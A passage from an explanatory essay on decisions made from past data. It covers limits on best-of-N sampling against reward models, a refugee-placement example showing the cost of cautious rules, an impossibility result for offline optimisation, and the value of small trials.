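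The researchers used half of the data to choose a limit on the number of draws and the other half to test it. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 points compared with always drawing 32. Across all 65, it added less than one point, because most reward models had no problem to correct. A standard measure, how often a reward model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, predicted the problem about equally well. Neither check shows what would happen with more draws than the developer tested, since 32 answers provide little information about the top thousandth of scores.

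### The cost of caution

In the four-town example, D was a bad choice that looked good. Suppose instead that its true chance of work were 60%, as the records suggested. Employment would then be 15 percentage points lower with the limit of 200 placements, and 10 points lower with the lower bound, than with neither. The loss would continue, because a policy that sends nobody to D never produces the records that could correct it.

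A better method can't always make up for what the data leave out. Qian and colleagues describe a proof by Eric Balkanski and Yaron Singer about a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. An analyst can learn these functions accurately on average, and can easily minimise them when free to test any input. But from past samples alone, no method can reliably find an input whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum, unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of input variables. This is because almost all samples look the same wherever the minimum is. Lyu and colleagues also find that when the best designs lie far enough from the data, no offline method can avoid over-optimistic predictions.

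An analyst who can collect new data should treat uncertainty differently. Kim and colleagues contrast offline methods, which avoid uncertain designs, with online methods, which choose promising but uncertain designs because testing them is informative. An online rule might add two standard errors where the cautious rule subtracts them. D would then score 82% and be the first town to try.

A small trial is often enough. Suppose 1,000 more refugees of this type will arrive and C's 50% is well established. The analyst thinks there is one chance in four that D's true rate is 60%, and otherwise that it is 40%. Sending the first 100 people to D instead of C would lose five jobs on average. The analyst could then tell from their outcomes which rate is right about 98 times in 100. If it is 60%, sending the other 900 to D would produce 90 more jobs than sending them to C. On average, the trial would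 therefore gain about 22 jobs later, compared with the five lost at the start.

The balance depends on how much harm a mistake does and who bears it. A laboratory can make a dozen doubtful proteins and throw most of them away. A doctor can't justify giving patients a possibly toxic dose to find out whether the response to dose is linear. Even the refugees in D might reasonably object to an expected loss that benefits later arrivals.
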